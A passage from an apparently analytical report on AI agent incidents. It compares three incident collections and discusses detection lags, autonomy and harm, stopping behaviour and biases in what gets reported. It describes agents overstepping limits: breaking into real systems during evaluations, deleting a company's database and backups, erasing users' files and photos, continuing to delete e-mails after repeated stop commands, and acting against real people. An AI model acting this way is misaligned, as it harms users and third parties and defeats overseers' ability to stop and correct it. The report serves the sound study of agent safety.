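| UK AI Security Institute's tests | July | Not given | August | Unclear | Open internet access and a misleading prompt |

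In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent reached a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, during an evaluation. OpenAI took 54 days to detect this, and the disclosure came 44 days later. Bouke describes the site as a statistics portal. If it held only statistics, the low value of the target probably limited the harm more than anything OpenAI did, so the case doesn't show that slow detection is harmless. Bouke also cites a report in The Record about growing doubts that the agent had hacked the portal at all.

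Anthropic's disclosure covered three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 each reached a real system that was mistaken for a practice target in the test. A research model broke into a computer after its own target had expired, then "ceased its attack" after identifying the computer as unrelated to its task. The harm from the same misconfiguration can therefore depend on whether the agent stops.

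Williams and Yampolskiy have no rating for whether an AI stops itself. They treat stopping as something operators do to an AI, which made more sense when few systems could recognise that they had gone too far. In another example, Google's Gemini broke into three real systems during a security firm's evaluation, and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real.

An agent that is willing to stop also needs a stop command that works. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail. It tried seven more times. Someone who saw only the outcome would have concluded that the model kept going.

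As in the Hugging Face case, the tests by the UK's AI Security Institute involved several agents and a faulty prompt that led them to treat their task as unsolvable. The agents then acted against real people and organisations. Bouke does not record how much harm they did, so it is hard to say what limited the harm. Disclosure came within two months of the event, compared with more than three months in the Australian case.

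### Three collections of incidents

A single case can show that a factor mattered once. Three larger collections of incidents, all from 2026, record some of what the framework covers. Bouke's audit is the smallest. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, cover a much wider range of events, including security flaws that nobody had exploited. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, look at what went wrong between agents and the people who used or encountered them.

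| | Bouke | Kumar and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 22 incidents | 487 records | 695 incidents |
| Selection | An agent attempted or caused something outside its approved scope, and a first-hand report exists | A public source documents an event or flaw that involves tools, delegated authority or another feature specific to agents | An entry in one of two public databases shows a real failure involving an agent and people |
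| Period | January 2025 to September 2026 | 2022 to September 2026 | Database entries up to June 2026 |
| Coding | Whether the task was possible, whether the agent stopped, what let it through, how many agents took part | Autonomy, cause, how the event became public, whether anyone suffered real harm | 12 kinds of failure, and low or high autonomy |
| Check on the coding | A second reader coded all 22 without seeing the first answers | A second reviewer checked every record but could see the existing labels | Two coders independently coded 139 incidents |

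The checks gave uneven results. In 86% of incidents, Bouke's two readers agreed on whether several agents had coordinated. They agreed on stopping in 77% and on whether the task was possible in only 55%. Most disagreements on the last question arose because one reader inferred an answer where the other wrote "unknown". Wang and colleagues' coders agreed almost perfectly on autonomy, but agreement is easier when there are only two levels. Wang and colleagues also found that 23 of 280 records they had passed over belonged in the study, which suggests that their search missed about 230 incidents in all.

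### Autonomy and harm

In the registry's records where a generative AI agent acted, the share with real harm was 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that need approval, 24% for partly autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. These figures do not prove that autonomy makes failures worse.

In the records Kumar and colleagues studied, whether an event counts as harmful depends almost entirely on how it became public. Of the 202 records that describe attacks in real use or failures without an attacker, 179 involved real harm. Of the 285 that describe researchers' demonstrations or responsibly reported flaws, only 5 did. The mix of these records also differs between levels of autonomy, so differences in harm between those levels may partly reflect how the events became public.

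Suppose autonomy has no effect on harm, and 90% of real-world events but only 1% of demonstrations involve harm. If real-world events make up 60% of the records for fully autonomous agents and 8% of those for agents that need approval, about 54% of the first group's records and 8% of the second's would involve harm. These shares match the registry's figures for the two groups, even though the agents are equally dangerous in this example. The assumed proportions are invented, but the registry does contain 33 real-world records for fully autonomous agents and only two for agents that need approval.

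Wang and colleagues find that all 12 of their kinds of failure occur at both low and high autonomy. They argue that greater autonomy changes the form a failure takes, because it determines what people can still see, stop and undo. Some of their cases match the framework's factors closely:

- A coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, which left no time to intervene.
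- An agent that was deleting a user's e-mails carried on after repeated commands to stop.
- A user who asked an agent to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing, and lost a folder with about 15 years of family photographs.
- An agent asked to clear one project's temporary files erased a whole section of a drive, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

All four agents were highly autonomous, but systems with little autonomy can also cause severe harm. A chatbot told a 76-year-old man with a cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet, and he died while trying to get there. Counting the chatbot's permissions would not have revealed that danger.

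The amount of work an agent does may also matter. Bouke reads a chart in OpenAI's report as showing that almost no agents used the message board at the three lowest settings for reasoning effort, while about 7% did at the highest. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on unreviewed steps, but the chart shows how often agents misbehaved, not how much harm each one did.

### Oversight and stopping

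In 13 of Bouke's 22 incidents, the agent reportedly continued when it could have stopped or asked for help. Five reports don't mention stopping. In 19 of the 22, the agent had open internet access from an environment that should have been closed.

Bouke uses a simple model to show why stopping matters. At each attempt, an agent has a chance e of doing something outside its scope and a chance g of stopping safely. If the task is impossible and nobody intervenes, the chance that the agent eventually goes outside its scope is

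e / (e + g).

With e at 1% and g at 4%, the chance that the agent goes outside its scope is 20%. If the agent never stops, g is zero and it will eventually go outside its scope. The calculation holds only if both chances stay constant, which is doubtful for an agent that learns from each attempt. It also ends at the first out-of-scope action, so it leaves out the kind of stopping that reduces severity, as when the research model broke into the wrong computer and then stopped.

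Wang and colleagues' data can't show whether human approval helps, because they place any agent that leads the work in the high-autonomy group, whether the user approves its proposals or only observes the results. They counted visibility problems in only 38 of the 695 incidents, but that count may be too low because news reports seldom describe what was on the user's screen.

None of the three collections tests whether ratings such as observability or correctability predict severity. Bouke records whether an incident had an effect outside the agent's scope, but not how large that effect was. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses and how well safeguards worked out of their analysis because too few sources reported them. Wang and colleagues say their counts reflect what people reported, and they draw no conclusions from differences between the counts.

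### Why the records cannot settle the question

Companies choose much of what outsiders learn about incidents. OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later. Their assignment did not cover the warnings in May, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, or the quality of the company's safeguards and response. They could therefore check the account of what the agents did but not most of the account of what people did, so the evidence on attention and correctability in this case comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

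OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says otherwise. They say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some of their editing but not their findings. They could not run the research model themselves. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to do so, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data.

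A few publishers that supply many records can also change the overall figures for a collection. In the registry, 24% of the records in which a generative agent acted involved real harm. Excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records raises that share to 40%.

Near misses are a larger gap in incident records, because there is usually no incident to report when a safeguard works. Bouke cites one experiment in which an agent attempted a prohibited action in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, and another in which an agent made an attempt in 92% of runs (23 of 25) and succeeded in 12% (3 of 25). The second agent tried more often, but because safeguards stopped most of its attempts, a list of successful violations would make it look better behaved than the first.

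Missing failures can also hide the effect of a factor that really does matter. Suppose closely watched systems and neglected systems each have 1,000 failures. Serious harm follows from 1% of failures in the first group and 10% in the second. Every serious failure becomes public, but only 1% of the harmless ones do:

| | Closely watched | Neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures, all public | 10 | 100 |
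| Harmless failures that become public | about 10 | 9 |
| Serious share of all failures | 1% | 10% |
| Serious share of public failures | about 50% | about 92% |

Neglect makes a failure ten times as likely to become serious, but less than twice as likely in the public record. A study that includes only harmful failures would find no difference, because every failure in it is serious. Wang and colleagues' collection is close to such a study, since it includes only breakdowns with negative consequences.

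Data on detection lags has a similar problem. A failure that nobody has noticed yet has no recorded lag, so the longest lags are missing. Bouke also finds that most reports of incidents during evaluations leave out the date of detection.

Finally, assessors know how each incident ended. Anyone who now reads the alert of 27 June knows that a break-in followed two weeks later, and is likely to rate OpenAI's attention as poor. The staff on call saw agents misusing an internal service in a test of hacking skills, which may well have looked like a nuisance. A fairer test would give assessors only documents written before the outcome and include other companies' alerts that no incident followed, but companies rarely publish such alerts.
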